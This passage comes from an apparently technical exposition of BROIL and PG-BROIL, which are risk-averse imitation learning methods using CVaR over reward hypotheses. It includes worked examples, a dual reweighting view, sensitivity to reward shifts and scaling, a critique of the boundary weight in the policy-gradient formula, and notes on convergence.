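| Mixed (x = 0.375) | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 0.75 | −2.25 |
| Always A (x = 1) | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 | −6 |

The robust objective is

λ(3 + 2x) + (1 − λ) min(10x, 6 − 6x)

The mean and the CVaR both rise with x up to x = 0.375, where the two returns are equal. Beyond that point the mean still rises at a rate of 2 but the CVaR falls at a rate of 6, so the objective changes at a rate of 2λ − 6(1 − λ) = 8λ − 6. This rate is negative when λ is below 0.75, so the best policy has x = 0.375, and positive when λ is above 0.75, so the best policy has x = 1.

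The mixed policy is best at low λ because either action alone has an expected return of 0 under one of the hypotheses, while the mixture has an expected return of 3.75 under both. But the mixture doesn't make a single choice safer. An agent that acts once gets nothing with probability 0.625 under hypothesis 1 and 0.375 under hypothesis 2, which averages to one half, the same as always choosing A or always choosing B. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies CVaR to the outcomes, so it covers chance as well as uncertainty about the decision process. On that measure, every policy in the example would score 0 and randomizing would gain nothing. Randomizing is useful when the agent faces the choice many times and the total return matters.

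The example also shows why behavior changes in jumps. A linear program has an optimum at a corner of its feasible region, and λ affects the objective but not the corners. One policy therefore stays optimal over an interval of λ, and then another becomes optimal. Here the policy stays the same as λ rises from 0.1 to 0.7, but raising λ from 0.74 to 0.76 makes the agent always choose A. At λ = 0.75, every x from 0.375 to 1 is optimal.

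Now suppose the demonstrator always chose B. The policy's margin over the demonstrator is 10x under hypothesis 1 and 6(1 − x) − 6 = −6x under hypothesis 2. Its mean is 2x and its CVaR is −6x, so the baseline regret objective is (8λ − 6)x. The best policy has x = 0, exact imitation, for λ below 0.75 and x = 1 above. If the demonstrator chose A a fifth of the time, the same calculation gives x = 0.2 for λ below 0.75. If the demonstrator always chose A, it gives x = 1 at every λ, because imitation and return-seeking then both lead to A.

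Minimizing baseline regret can lead to a randomized policy, even when the demonstrator is deterministic. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) gives an example with two possible transition models. One change to the baseline policy gains 1 under the first model and nothing under the second, and another change does the reverse. No deterministic policy is sure to improve on the baseline, but choosing between the two changes with equal probability gains 0.5 in expectation under both models.

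### Imitating where uncertain, improving where confident

With a linear reward, the margin over the demonstrator under hypothesis i is a sum over features:

wᵢᵀ(μ − μ_E) = Σⱼ wᵢ[j] (μ[j] − μ_E[j])

In an appendix, Javed and colleagues use this sum to explain the baseline's effect. If the policy and the demonstrator encounter feature j equally often, the difference in brackets is zero and the weight on that feature drops out, however uncertain it is. If the frequencies differ, uncertainty about the weight still affects the sum. The policy can then do worse than the demonstrator by visiting something new that turns out to be bad, or by skipping something the demonstrator visited that turns out to be good.

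Suppose both actions in the example lead through a doorway, and passing through it is worth 0 under hypothesis 1 and −4 under hypothesis 2. Every policy passes through it once, as did the demonstrator. Under hypothesis 2, the doorway lowers the policy's return and the demonstrator's return by 4 each, so the margins remain 10x and −6x.

Even at low λ, BROIL can improve on the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator also paused on the way, and the pause lowers the return by 1 under both hypotheses. A policy that chooses B without pausing then beats the demonstrator by 1 under either hypothesis. Skipping the pause adds 1 to both the mean and the CVaR, so BROIL skips it at every λ, though at λ below 0.75 it still copies the choice of B.

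A BROIL policy can move from imitation to return-seeking as data accumulates, with no change to λ. Suppose λ = 0 and α = 0.95, and further evidence shifts probability toward hypothesis 1. While hypothesis 2 has at least 5 percent probability, it fills the whole tail and the policy stays with B. Below 5 percent, the tail also includes some of hypothesis 1. The CVaR of choosing A reaches zero when hypothesis 2 makes up 62.5 percent of the tail, since 0.625 × (−6) + 0.375 × 10 = 0. That corresponds to a probability of 3.125 percent for hypothesis 2, which is 62.5 percent of 5 percent. Once hypothesis 2 is less probable than that, the policy departs from the demonstration and takes A, even at this most cautious setting of λ.

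A similar threshold holds when performance is normally distributed. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, give the closed form, which for returns is CVaR = mean − k(α) × standard deviation. The factor k is about 1.40 at α = 0.8, 2.06 at α = 0.95 and 2.67 at α = 0.99. The BROIL objective then becomes

mean − (1 − λ) k(α) × standard deviation

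If a policy matches the demonstrator except for a change of d in one feature's count, and that feature's weight has mean m and standard deviation s, then the policy's margin over the demonstrator has mean md and standard deviation s|d|. The change improves the baseline regret objective only if |m|/s exceeds (1 − λ)k(α). At α = 0.95, the weight's mean has to be more than 2.06 standard deviations from zero when λ = 0, and more than 1.03 when λ = 0.5.

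### A worst case over reweighted posteriors

There is a second way to write the BROIL objective, which explains the threshold of 0.75 and shows what a policy is guarding against. It starts from the formula for CVaR as a maximum over σ. The positive part (y)₊ equals the largest value of ty for t between 0 and 1. Substituting this for each hypothesis, with qᵢ = pᵢtᵢ/(1 − α), turns the expression inside the maximum into the smallest value, over the allowed q, of

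σ(1 − Σᵢ qᵢ) + Σᵢ qᵢψᵢ

Linear programming duality lets the maximum over σ and the minimum over q change places. If the qᵢ did not sum to 1, some σ would make the expression as large as one liked, so the minimum must use weights that do. What remains is

CVaR[ψ] = min over q of Σᵢ qᵢψᵢ, with Σᵢ qᵢ = 1 and 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/(1 − α)

CVaR is thus the worst average performance that anyone can produce by redistributing the probabilities, provided no hypothesis grows by more than a factor of 1/(1 − α). *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) uses the same identity for chance in the environment. Adding the mean, with ξᵢ = λpᵢ + (1 − λ)qᵢ, gives the whole BROIL objective:

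min over ξ of Σᵢ ξᵢψᵢ, with Σᵢ ξᵢ = 1 and λpᵢ ≤ ξᵢ ≤ pᵢ(1 − λα)/(1 − α)

Lobo and colleagues proved this for uncertain transitions, with λ weighting the CVaR instead of the mean. An imagined adversary must leave every hypothesis at least a fraction λ of its original probability. How far the adversary can raise a hypothesis's probability depends on both λ and α. At λ = 0, the limit is 5 times the original probability when α = 0.8, 20 times when α = 0.95 and 100 times when α = 0.99.

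In the two-action example, let ξ₁ be the weight on hypothesis 1. Action A is then worth 10ξ₁ and action B is worth 6(1 − ξ₁), so they are equal at ξ₁ = 0.375. The floor requires ξ₁ to be at least λ/2. If λ is below 0.75, the adversary can push ξ₁ down to 0.375 or lower, where B is worth at least as much as A. If λ is above 0.75, ξ₁ stays above 0.375, and A is the better action under every permitted reweighting.

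When only the reward is uncertain, a BROIL policy is also optimal for one ordinary reward function, a pessimistic version of the posterior mean. Returns are linear in the reward, so a policy's weighted average return equals its return under the single averaged reward Σᵢ ξᵢrᵢ. The policy is chosen to maximize the objective, and the adversary chooses the weights ξᵢ to minimize it. The objective is linear in each choice and both choices come from convex sets, so by the minimax theorem there is a policy and a set of weights that are best against each other. The policy is then optimal for the averaged reward those weights define. The same argument works for the baseline regret objective, because the demonstrator's return doesn't depend on the policy. It fails when the transitions are uncertain, because averaging returns over several transition models does not give the return under any one model.

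Planning for the pessimistic reward alone would not recover the policy. In the example, when λ is below 0.75 under the robust objective, that reward gives both actions 3.75, so every policy is optimal for it and only solving the full program gives x = 0.375. The pessimistic reward is more useful for inspection. Linear programming solvers report a multiplier for each constraint, and the multiplier on hypothesis i's constraint is (1 − λ)qᵢ, so a user can see which hypotheses shaped the policy and check whether they are worth guarding against.

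Under the same bounds, CVaR becomes the plain worst case when the worst hypothesis has probability at least 1 − α. Its ceiling pᵢ/(1 − α) is then at least 1, so the adversary can put all the weight on it, and CVaR equals performance under that hypothesis. Sarykalin and colleagues illustrate this with four equally likely losses and α = 7/8, where CVaR is the largest loss. With six equally likely losses and α = 7/12, the tail holds two and a half of them, and CVaR gives weights of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5 to the three largest.

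The rule applies to one policy at a time, because different policies have different worst hypotheses. If every hypothesis has probability at least 1 − α, the rule applies to all policies, so BROIL at λ = 0 reduces to the worst-case program. This can happen unintentionally. Javed and colleagues thinned one posterior to 20 samples and set α = 0.95, so each hypothesis had probability exactly 1 − α and the CVaR was the return under the worst sample. The method still differed from worst-case planning over all conceivable rewards, because the samples came from the posterior and λ was above 0.

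### What the demonstrator guarantees

If the demonstrator's occupancies are known exactly, they satisfy the flow constraints, so copying the demonstrator is always among the options in the linear program. As in Syed and Schapire's game, copying scores zero, and the best policy cannot score less:

λ · mean margin + (1 − λ) · CVaR of margin ≥ 0

CVaR never exceeds the mean, so the mean margin cannot be negative either. At any λ, then, the expected improvement over the demonstrator under the posterior is zero or better. The tail has this assurance only at λ = 0. For λ between 0 and 1, rearranging the inequality gives a weaker bound:

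CVaR of margin ≥ −(λ / (1 − λ)) · mean margin

At λ = 0.5 the tail loss can be no larger than the mean gain, and at λ = 0.8 it can be up to four times as large. In the two-action example at λ = 0.8, the policy always chooses A. Its margin over the demonstrator has a mean of 2 and a CVaR of −6, within the bound of −8, so it does better than the demonstrator on average but clearly worse in the tail.

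Even at λ = 0, the assurance concerns the average over the tail, so the policy can still do badly under a single hypothesis. If hypothesis 2 has a probability of 3 percent and α = 0.95, the policy chooses A, and the CVaR of its margin is 0.6 × (−6) + 0.4 × 10 = 0.4. But if hypothesis 2 is true, the policy does worse than the demonstrator by 6. Petrik and colleagues get a stronger result by optimizing the worst case over a set of transition models. Their policy does at least as well as the baseline under every model in the set, and so in reality if the set contains the true model. However, their optimization problem is NP-hard, whereas BROIL with uncertain rewards remains a linear program.

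The example also shows why the two policies should be compared under the same reward hypothesis. A common safety test accepts a new policy only if a pessimistic estimate of its return beats an optimistic estimate of the old policy's return. Action B's pessimistic return is 0 and its optimistic return is 6, so B would fail this test even when compared with itself.

The guarantee weakens when the demonstrator's feature counts are estimates. For example, if the robot's owner always started two tiles from the door, no policy that starts in the far corner can match such low counts of white floor. A margin of zero may then be impossible, and the best score may be negative. The guarantee also does not cover a true reward that the posterior has missed, and Brown and colleagues state that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

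### Shifting and scaling a hypothesis

Adding a constant to every policy's return under one hypothesis changes the robust solution, even though it doesn't change which policy is best if that hypothesis is true. The doorway in the example adds such a constant. With −4 added under hypothesis 2, the robust objective balances 10x against 2 − 6x, and the best x at low λ falls from 0.375 to 0.125. In general, adding a constant c under hypothesis 2 gives x = (6 + c)/16, as long as that lies between 0 and 1. At c = −6 the cautious agent always chooses B, and at c = 10 it always chooses A. The baseline regret solution stays at x = 0 for any c, because the constant is also added to the demonstrator's return.

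This matters because the demonstrations often don't fix the constants. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study which changes to a reward leave the data unaffected. One of them, potential shaping, adds γf(s′) − f(s) to the reward for every move from state s to state s′, where f is any bounded function of the state. When these additions are discounted and summed along a trajectory, they all cancel except −f(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If f has the same value k at every starting state, every policy's return drops by k. The optimal Q-values in a state s all drop by f(s), so the softmax likelihood of each demonstrated action doesn't change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that potential shaping together with positive scaling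 corresponds exactly to multiplying trajectory returns by a positive number and adding a constant.

Rankings also can't identify a constant added to the returns of trajectories with the same start, because it cancels in the likelihood. A reward built from a few features may be unable to express such a shift, but then the choice of features, rather than the demonstrations, has fixed the constant.

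*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats a hand-written reward as evidence about the intended one and plans for the worst of the sampled rewards. It ran into this problem with features. If an action's features all happen to be zero, the agent picks that action unless the alternative is better under every sampled reward. The paper calls this undesirable, because the zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary, and concludes that rewards need a reference point. It compared the starting state, the average feature counts from the training environment, and a measure of how much reward each hypothesis makes available. The training counts worked best, probably because the test environments resembled the training ones, and the paper suggests that the right choice depends on the situation. Baseline regret similarly uses a deliberately chosen zero point, the demonstrator's feature counts.

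A reference point does not remove the effect of reward scale, because hypotheses with larger rewards still count for more in both the mean and the tail. Halving every reward under hypothesis 2 lowers B's return there from 6 to 3 but leaves each hypothesis's best action unchanged. Even so, the robust solution at low λ moves from x = 0.375 to 3/13, about 0.23, and the value of λ at which the agent switches to A falls from 0.75 to about 0.46. The baseline regret solution has the same new switching point, so at λ = 0.6 the agent goes from copying the demonstrator to always choosing A. Doubling the rewards under hypothesis 2 instead gives B the higher mean return, and the baseline regret policy then never departs from the demonstrator's policy.

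The usual remedy is to normalize the weights. Brown and colleagues scale every weight vector to a Euclidean length of 1, whereas Javed and colleagues report making the absolute values sum to 1. A hypothesis with all its weight on one feature has a weight of 1 under both rules. One that spreads its weight evenly over four features has weights of 0.5 under the Euclidean rule and 0.25 under the other, which halves its influence on the policy. Neither rule equalizes returns, which also depend on how often the agent can reach each feature. Drawing strong conclusions from λ in BROIL therefore requires comparing the range of returns across hypotheses first.

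### Choosing λ and α without the true reward

Calculating a policy's mean and CVaR under the posterior does not require the true reward. The efficient frontier, a term from portfolio theory, is the set of policies for which neither number can improve without worsening the other. In the example with the robust objective, the frontier is the straight line from the mixed policy, with mean and CVaR both 3.75, to always choosing A, with a mean of 5 and a CVaR of 0. Always choosing B is not on the frontier because the mixed policy has a higher mean and a higher CVaR.

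Along this line, each extra point of mean return lowers CVaR by three points. The ratio λ/(1 − λ) is the most CVaR the user will give up for one more point of mean return, and it equals 3 at λ = 0.75, which is where the solution jumps. A practical way to choose λ is to solve the program for many values, plot the frontier, and look for a stretch where a small drop in mean return brings a large gain in CVaR. It also helps to look at what the policies do, since points of reward have no natural unit. For some experiments, Javed and colleagues tuned λ on the true score and reported the best value, but a user without that score can't do this.

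Sweeping λ finds the ends of a straight stretch of the frontier but not the points between them. In the example, no value of λ reliably gives a CVaR of at least 2. Maximizing the mean subject to CVaR ≥ 2 gives x = 2/3, with a mean of 4.33, and is still a linear program. A limit on tail loss may also be easier to state and defend than a weight. *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2020) also imposes risk as a constraint, with the entropic risk measure and uncertain transitions.

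Javed and colleagues found that λ had little or no effect on behavior when α was 0.8 or less, and that only higher values of α gave policies different from those that maximize expected reward. The reweighting bounds may explain this. At α = 0.8, a hypothesis with a probability of 2 percent can receive at most 10 percent of the weight, which may be too little to change the best policy, whereas at α = 0.98 it can receive all of it.

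But 0.8 is not a general threshold. In the two-action example, λ matters unless α is below 0.2, and in the robot's choice between the shortcut and the detour, measured by returns, it matters unless α is below 0.25. If performance were normally distributed, α = 0.8 with λ = 0 would give the same policy as α = 0.95 with λ = 0.32, because only the product (1 − λ)k(α) matters. The finding probably reflects tasks in which the harm comes from a few improbable hypotheses.

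The effect of tail size also appears to vary by task in experiments with other kinds of uncertainty. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (2022) trained a simulated robot to insert a peg and got the best results when the tail was the worst half of the cases, since smaller tails can make the policy too conservative. In *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026), where the agent is unsure which state it is in, the risk-averse planner's tail cost on a laser-tag task stayed near 20 for every tail share from 1 to 50 percent, while a risk-neutral planner's tail cost rose to 167 when the tail shrank to 1 percent.

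A very high α puts the most weight on the part of the posterior that the model describes least reliably. Sarykalin and colleagues warn that CVaR can perform worse than value at risk on new data when the tail is badly modelled, and suggest mixing CVaRs at several tail levels. BROIL already mixes two levels, since it combines the CVaR at the chosen α with the mean, which is the CVaR at α = 0. A reasonable starting value for 1 − α is the smallest probability at which a hypothesis should still be able to determine the policy at λ = 0. If that probability is 1 percent, then α = 0.99.

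## The policy-gradient version for continuous control

Policy gradient methods don't need the list of states or the transition probabilities that the linear program requires. They represent the policy as a function with adjustable parameters θ, usually a neural network that takes the numbers describing the state as input. They run the policy, record which actions turned out well, and change θ to make those actions more likely. PG-BROIL, which Javed and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies this method to the BROIL objective, so it can control a robot arm, which has too many possible states to list.

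In exchange, the method is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy. The agent also has to act while it learns, either in the real environment or in a simulator. The CVaR term makes the final policy cautious, but the method doesn't prevent the robot from stepping on the red tiles during training.

### From the objective to an update

For a single known reward r, the gradient of the return with respect to θ is

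∇ρ(π, r) = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(sₜ, aₜ) · Aʳ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The advantage Aʳ(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy, minus the policy's average return from s. Moving θ along this gradient makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Recorded runs of the current policy, called rollouts, give an estimate of the expectation.

Suppose there are N reward hypotheses with probabilities pᵢ, and let vᵢ be the policy's return under hypothesis i. The gradient of the objective's mean term is Σᵢ pᵢ∇vᵢ. The CVaR term is the same maximum over the threshold σ as in the linear program, with vᵢ as the performance.

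For a fixed policy, the expression inside that maximum is piecewise linear in σ, and its slope changes only where σ equals one of the vᵢ. The best threshold σ* is therefore one of N known numbers, and trying them all finds it. Javed and colleagues then hold σ* fixed and differentiate the rest. A hypothesis whose return exceeds σ* has no shortfall and contributes nothing. Any other hypothesis contributes pᵢ/(1 − α) times the gradient of its return. Adding the two terms of the objective gives an ordinary policy gradient in which the following weight replaces the advantage:

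Wₜ = Σᵢ pᵢ Aᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) · [ λ + ((1 − λ)/(1 − α)) · 1(vᵢ ≤ σ*) ]

Aᵢ is the advantage under hypothesis i. The complete algorithm is:

1. Start with initial parameters θ and a list of reward hypotheses with their probabilities.
2. Run the current policy and record a set of rollouts.
3. For each hypothesis, add up its rewards along every rollout and average over the rollouts. The result is vᵢ.
4. Evaluate the CVaR expression at σ = v₁, …, v_N and keep the σ with the highest value as σ*.
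5. Compute Wₜ for every step of every rollout. Sum ∇log π(sₜ, aₜ) · Wₜ over the steps and average over the rollouts.
6. Move θ a small step along this gradient and return to step 2 with the new policy.

The earlier example with two actions, where A returns 10 and 0 under the two hypotheses and B returns 0 and 6, shows the update at work. Suppose the current policy picks each action half the time, so its returns are 5 and 3, and let α = 0.5. Both candidate thresholds, 3 and 5, give a CVaR of 3. Taking the lower one puts only hypothesis 2 in the tail. The advantage of A is 5 under hypothesis 1 and −3 under hypothesis 2, so its weight is

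W(A) = 0.5λ · 5 − (1 − 0.5λ) · 3 = 4λ − 3

The update makes A more likely if λ is above 0.75 and less likely if λ is below 0.75, the same threshold at which the linear program's solution jumped.

For a fixed policy, advantages are linear in the reward, so each update is an ordinary policy-gradient step for a single combined reward. This reward is like the pessimistic reward behind the exact solution, and the algorithm recomputes it after every batch of rollouts.

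The method adds little computation. It needs N reward evaluations per recorded step instead of one, but no more rollouts than an ordinary policy gradient method. Javed and colleagues stress this because collecting experience is often the bottleneck in reinforcement learning. Their standard settings use 4,000 environment steps per training epoch, so 20 hypotheses require 80,000 reward evaluations and 2,000 hypotheses require 8 million. If the rewards are linear in known features, one matrix multiplication computes them all.

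### The baseline regret and PPO forms

For the baseline regret objective, the algorithm subtracts the demonstrator's estimated return under hypothesis i from vᵢ before finding σ*. The demonstrator's return doesn't depend on θ, so subtracting it leaves each hypothesis's gradient the same and changes only which hypotheses are in the tail.

That can reverse an update. In the two-action example, suppose λ = 0, the policy picks A a fifth of the time and the demonstrator always picked B. The policy's returns are 2 under hypothesis 1 and 4.8 under hypothesis 2, so the robust objective puts hypothesis 1 in the tail and pushes the policy toward A. Its margins over the demonstrator are 2 and −1.2, so the baseline regret objective puts hypothesis 2 in the tail and pushes the policy toward B.

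Javed and colleagues suggest that subtracting the demonstrator's return may also make the gradient estimate less noisy. That return affects only the choice of tail, so subtracting it could reduce noise only by making the tail change less from batch to batch, and it can't reduce noise at all when λ = 1. They estimate the demonstrator's return by adding up undiscounted rewards over the length of the demonstrations. If the demonstrations run longer than the agent's rollouts, the comparison favors the demonstrator, who had more time to collect reward.

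For all their tasks except CartPole, a simple benchmark in which a cart balances a pole, Javed and colleagues built PG-BROIL on proximal policy optimization (PPO). This popular algorithm takes several gradient steps on each batch and limits how far the policy can move. Let κ be the probability of a recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO-clip, the variant they use, maximizes the average of

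min( κWₜ, (1 + ε)Wₜ ) if Wₜ ≥ 0, and min( κWₜ, (1 − ε)Wₜ ) if Wₜ < 0

The only change from standard PPO is that Wₜ replaces the advantage. With the paper's setting of ε = 0.2, the objective stops rewarding increases in a good action's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value, or decreases in a bad action's probability below 0.8 times its old value. The threshold σ* stays fixed while PPO works through a batch, so the list of tail hypotheses can be slightly out of date by the last step.

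### The weight of the boundary hypothesis

Holding σ* fixed causes an error when the reward distribution is a finite list. The threshold equals the return of one particular hypothesis, the boundary hypothesis b, and it moves with that return when θ changes. Substituting σ* = v_b before differentiating gives

∇CVaR = Σ_below (pᵢ/(1 − α)) ∇vᵢ + ( 1 − Σ_below pᵢ/(1 − α) ) ∇v_b

where the sums run over the hypotheses with returns below v_b. Each of these has its full weight pᵢ/(1 − α), and the boundary hypothesis takes only what remains, so that the weights sum to 1. The dual form of CVaR, the minimum over reweighted posteriors, leads to the same weights. The indicator in the formula that Javed and colleagues print gives the boundary hypothesis its full p_b/(1 − α) as well. The total can then exceed 1 by as much as p_b/(1 − α). A strict inequality in the indicator would err in the other direction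 by giving the boundary hypothesis nothing.

The CartPole experiment uses seven equally likely hypotheses and α = 0.95. Each hypothesis has probability 1/7, which is larger than the 5 percent tail, so the CVaR is the return under the worst hypothesis, and the correct weight on that hypothesis is 1. The printed formula gives it a weight of (1/7)/0.05, or about 2.86.

An excess in the tail term acts like a lower λ. If the tail weights sum to c instead of 1, the update points in the same direction as a correct update with

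λ′ = λ / ( λ + c(1 − λ) )

as long as only one hypothesis is in the tail. With c = 2.86, settings of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 behave like 0.08, 0.26 and 0.58. If several hypotheses are in the tail, the boundary one also has too much influence relative to the others, so no change of λ would correct the direction exactly.

The simple reward in this version of CartPole shows how the shift affects behavior. It is the cart's position, negative on the left and positive on the right, times an unknown number between −1 and 0.2. Let X be the sum of the positions over an episode, averaged over episodes. The mean return across hypotheses is −0.4X, so the cart should go left to maximize the mean alone. The worst hypothesis on the left is 0.2, which gives a return of 0.2X, and the worst on the right is −1, which gives −X. Both returns are negative, so staying in the middle is the safest choice.

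When the cart is on the left, the BROIL objective has slope −0.4λ + 0.2(1 − λ) in X. The slope is positive, pushing the cart back to the middle, only if λ is below 1/3. With the printed weight, the slope is −0.4λ + 0.57(1 − λ), which stays positive up to λ = 0.59. For λ between 1/3 and 0.59, the printed gradient keeps the cart in the middle although the stated objective is higher on the left. If the experiments used the formula as printed, their λ values overstate the weight on the mean. The policies are still ordered correctly from cautious to risk-neutral, because λ′ rises with λ.

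Ties between thresholds can do more damage than this. In the two-action example, both candidate thresholds gave a CVaR of 3. Choosing 5 instead of 3 would place both hypotheses in the tail at full weight, and the weight on action A would become 2 − λ. The update would then favor A at every λ, even at λ = 0, where it should favor B. The same tie can occur with 20 equally likely posterior samples and α = 0.95, which Javed and colleagues used when learning from demonstrations. The worst and second-worst returns are then equally good thresholds, and the choice between them may depend on rounding error.

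With many hypotheses, the excess is usually negligible. With 2,000 equally likely ones, α = 0.95 and no ties, it is at most 0.01. For short lists, it is easy to correct by sorting the hypotheses by return and assigning the full weights from the worst upward until the total reaches 1.

The indicator is common in this literature because it is exact for continuous distributions. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (Wang, Lin and Zhou, 2025) uses it in a policy gradient for uncertain dynamics and states that it requires the probability of an outcome exactly equal to the value at risk to be zero. A list of reward hypotheses always violates that condition. Javed and colleagues rejected the tail-average definition of CVaR for this reason and chose the form with σ, but using the indicator brings back the same requirement.

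The boundary causes no problem in the better-known case, where the CVaR is taken over the returns of individual rollouts. Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015) derive the gradient for that case from the dual form in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*. In their setting, the policy changes the probability of each outcome, and each outcome's contribution to the gradient includes its distance from the quantile as a factor. This factor is zero at the boundary, so the weight there makes no difference. In PG-BROIL, the policy changes the returns while the probabilities of the hypotheses stay fixed, so the gradient has no such factor.

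### Instability near λ = 0

Javed and colleagues report that training can become unstable when λ is close to 0. On a navigation task called Pointmass, the policy trained with λ = 0 had both a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the one trained with λ = 0.2. An exact solution at λ = 0 could not have the lower CVaR, so the optimization must have failed. They suggest that the instability could come from an excessive focus on the tail and from the indicator, which makes the gradient jump whenever a hypothesis enters or leaves the tail.

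Such a jump could cause trouble in CartPole. At λ = 0, the correct slope of the objective is 0.2 when X is just below zero and −1 when it is just above. The slope doesn't shrink as the policy approaches the best point, so steps of constant size carry the policy back and forth across that point. Correcting the boundary weight would make the steps smaller but wouldn't remove the problem. Reducing the step size during training would help.

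To test the second explanation, they replaced CVaR with the entropic risk measure, which has no such jumps:

ERM[X] = −(1/η) log E[ exp(−ηX) ]

A higher value is better, and η > 0 sets the aversion to risk. In the update, the tail weight of hypothesis i becomes

pᵢ exp(−ηvᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(−ηvⱼ)

This is a softmax that gives more weight to hypotheses with low returns. The weights always sum to 1, so the boundary problem disappears. As η approaches 0, the weights approach the original probabilities, and as η grows, they concentrate on the worst hypothesis.

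Rescaling the rewards changes how the entropic measure weights the hypotheses, but not how CVaR does. For the robot's shortcut, whose returns are −4 with probability 0.7 and −6, −12 and −24 with probability 0.1 each, the entropic measure with η = 0.1 gives the worst hypothesis 41 percent of the weight. Doubling every reward raises that to 80 percent. CVaR at α = 0.8 gives half the weight to each of the two worst hypotheses in both cases, because its weights depend only on the hypotheses' order and probabilities.

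The results with the entropic measure were much like those with CVaR. On CartPole, Javed and colleagues found similar stability and a similar trade-off between mean and risk. On Pointmass, the policies for λ = 0 and λ = 0.2 cut through the edge of the region with uncertain cost, which the CVaR policies had avoided entirely. On TrashBot, where a simulated robot collects litter, the best λ was 0.7 instead of 0.8.

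This counts against the indicator as the main cause of the instability, but the CartPole test is weak evidence. It used η = 0.001, so the returns of two equally likely hypotheses had to differ by 693 for one to get twice the weight of the other. If the returns differed by much less, the entropic objective was close to the plain mean at every λ, and we can learn little about risk-averse training from its stability.

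The printed weights may be another cause. The Pointmass task has five hypotheses about the uncertain region, the worst has a probability of 5 percent, and α = 0.96. If one rollout in a batch enters the region and earns the penalty, only the worst hypothesis is in the tail, with a weight of 0.05/0.04 = 1.25. If no rollout enters it, all five hypotheses give the same return, so the indicator is 1 for all of them and their total weight is 1/0.04 = 25.

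The tail term can thus grow twentyfold from one batch to the next. This happens to policies that have learned to stay out, which a low λ produces. PPO's clipping limits the effect of large updates but may not remove it. The entropic measure gave similar results even though its weights don't have this defect, which suggests that the defect was not the only cause.

### A tail of reward functions and a tail of rollouts

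Methods that guard against chance in the environment apply CVaR to the returns of individual rollouts, which uses experience inefficiently. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes how the standard estimator updates the policy only on the worst rollouts. With 100 rollouts and a tail of 5 percent, it uses five and discards the other 95.

The policy therefore never learns from its best runs, a problem known as blindness to success. If all the returns in the tail are equal, the gradient can vanish, because each rollout's distance from the quantile is zero.

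A smaller tail also makes the estimate noisier. Tangri and Calliess (*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, 2026) prove that under some regularity conditions, the relative variance of such an estimate (its variance divided by its squared size) grows in proportion to 1/(tail share × number of rollouts). Shrinking the tail from 5 percent to 1 percent therefore requires five times as many rollouts for the same relative precision. In their experiments on a small frozen-lake grid, the relative variance of a CVaR constraint rose as the tail shrank, as predicted, while the relative variance of a constraint based on the cost's mean and variance stayed flat.

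PG-BROIL discards the reward hypotheses outside the tail but keeps every rollout. It scores all 100 rollouts under each remaining hypothesis, and actions from a rollout that does well under the worst hypothesis become more likely. A smaller tail leaves fewer hypotheses, but PG-BROIL can sample more from the posterior without collecting more environment data.

Some noise remains because the algorithm estimates the returns vᵢ from a limited number of rollouts and may put the wrong hypotheses in the tail. Picking the lowest of these noisy estimates also makes the estimated CVaR too low on average.

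At λ = 0, the PG-BROIL update still ignores every hypothesis outside the tail, so the agent gets no credit for improvements that matter only under those hypotheses. This may be part of what Javed and colleagues mean by an excessive focus on the tail. Even a small positive λ brings all the hypotheses back into the update through the mean term.

Recent remedies for the rollout version make use of the discarded data. Because CVaR is the average of the quantiles in the tail, Luo and Delage mix the usual gradient with a gradient for those quantiles, which a learned value function can estimate from every rollout. The mixture leaves the objective unchanged, and it consistently outperformed existing methods on tasks where they could check whether the behavior was risk-averse.

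Jeong and Hong (2026), in *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping*, study the narrower problem of deciding when to stop a process, such as when to exercise a financial option. Among other changes, they first train on the mean of all outcomes, then gradually shrink the tail to its target size. Across 24 versions of an option problem, their method reached the highest average CVaR among the CVaR methods they tested.

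PG-BROIL keeps α fixed throughout training, but gradual tightening looks easy to add. Starting at α = 0 and raising it slowly would let the agent learn the basic task before the worst hypotheses dominate the updates. This would not remove the kink at the final α, so it would probably work best with shrinking steps.

### What theory says about convergence

Javed and colleagues support PG-BROIL with experiments but do not prove that it converges. The closest theory comes from Wang and colleagues, who assume a known objective but unknown transition probabilities. They place a posterior on the parameters of the dynamics, apply a coherent risk measure such as CVaR to the loss over that posterior, and reduce the risk by policy gradient. The loss can be any convex function of the policy's occupancies, including ordinary expected cost.

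Their first result is that, for a fixed posterior, after T updates with r posterior samples each, the expected size of the gradient at a randomly chosen iterate is at most of order T^(−1/2) + r^(−1/2). Halving the bound takes four times as many updates with four times as many samples in each, or 16 times as many samples in total. A small gradient only shows that the policy is near a stationary point, which may not be the best policy. Wang and colleagues attribute this limitation to the fact that the combinations of occupancies one policy can produce under several transition models do not form a convex set, which also makes uncertain transitions hard to handle with linear programming.

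A stronger result holds when the agent alternates between collecting data and updating its policy. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the true dynamics, and the performance of the best policy for the posterior approaches that of the best policy for the real environment. With enough updates in each round, the algorithm comes within any chosen error of that optimum. The proof assumes, among other things, that policy parameters and occupancies correspond one to one, at least locally.

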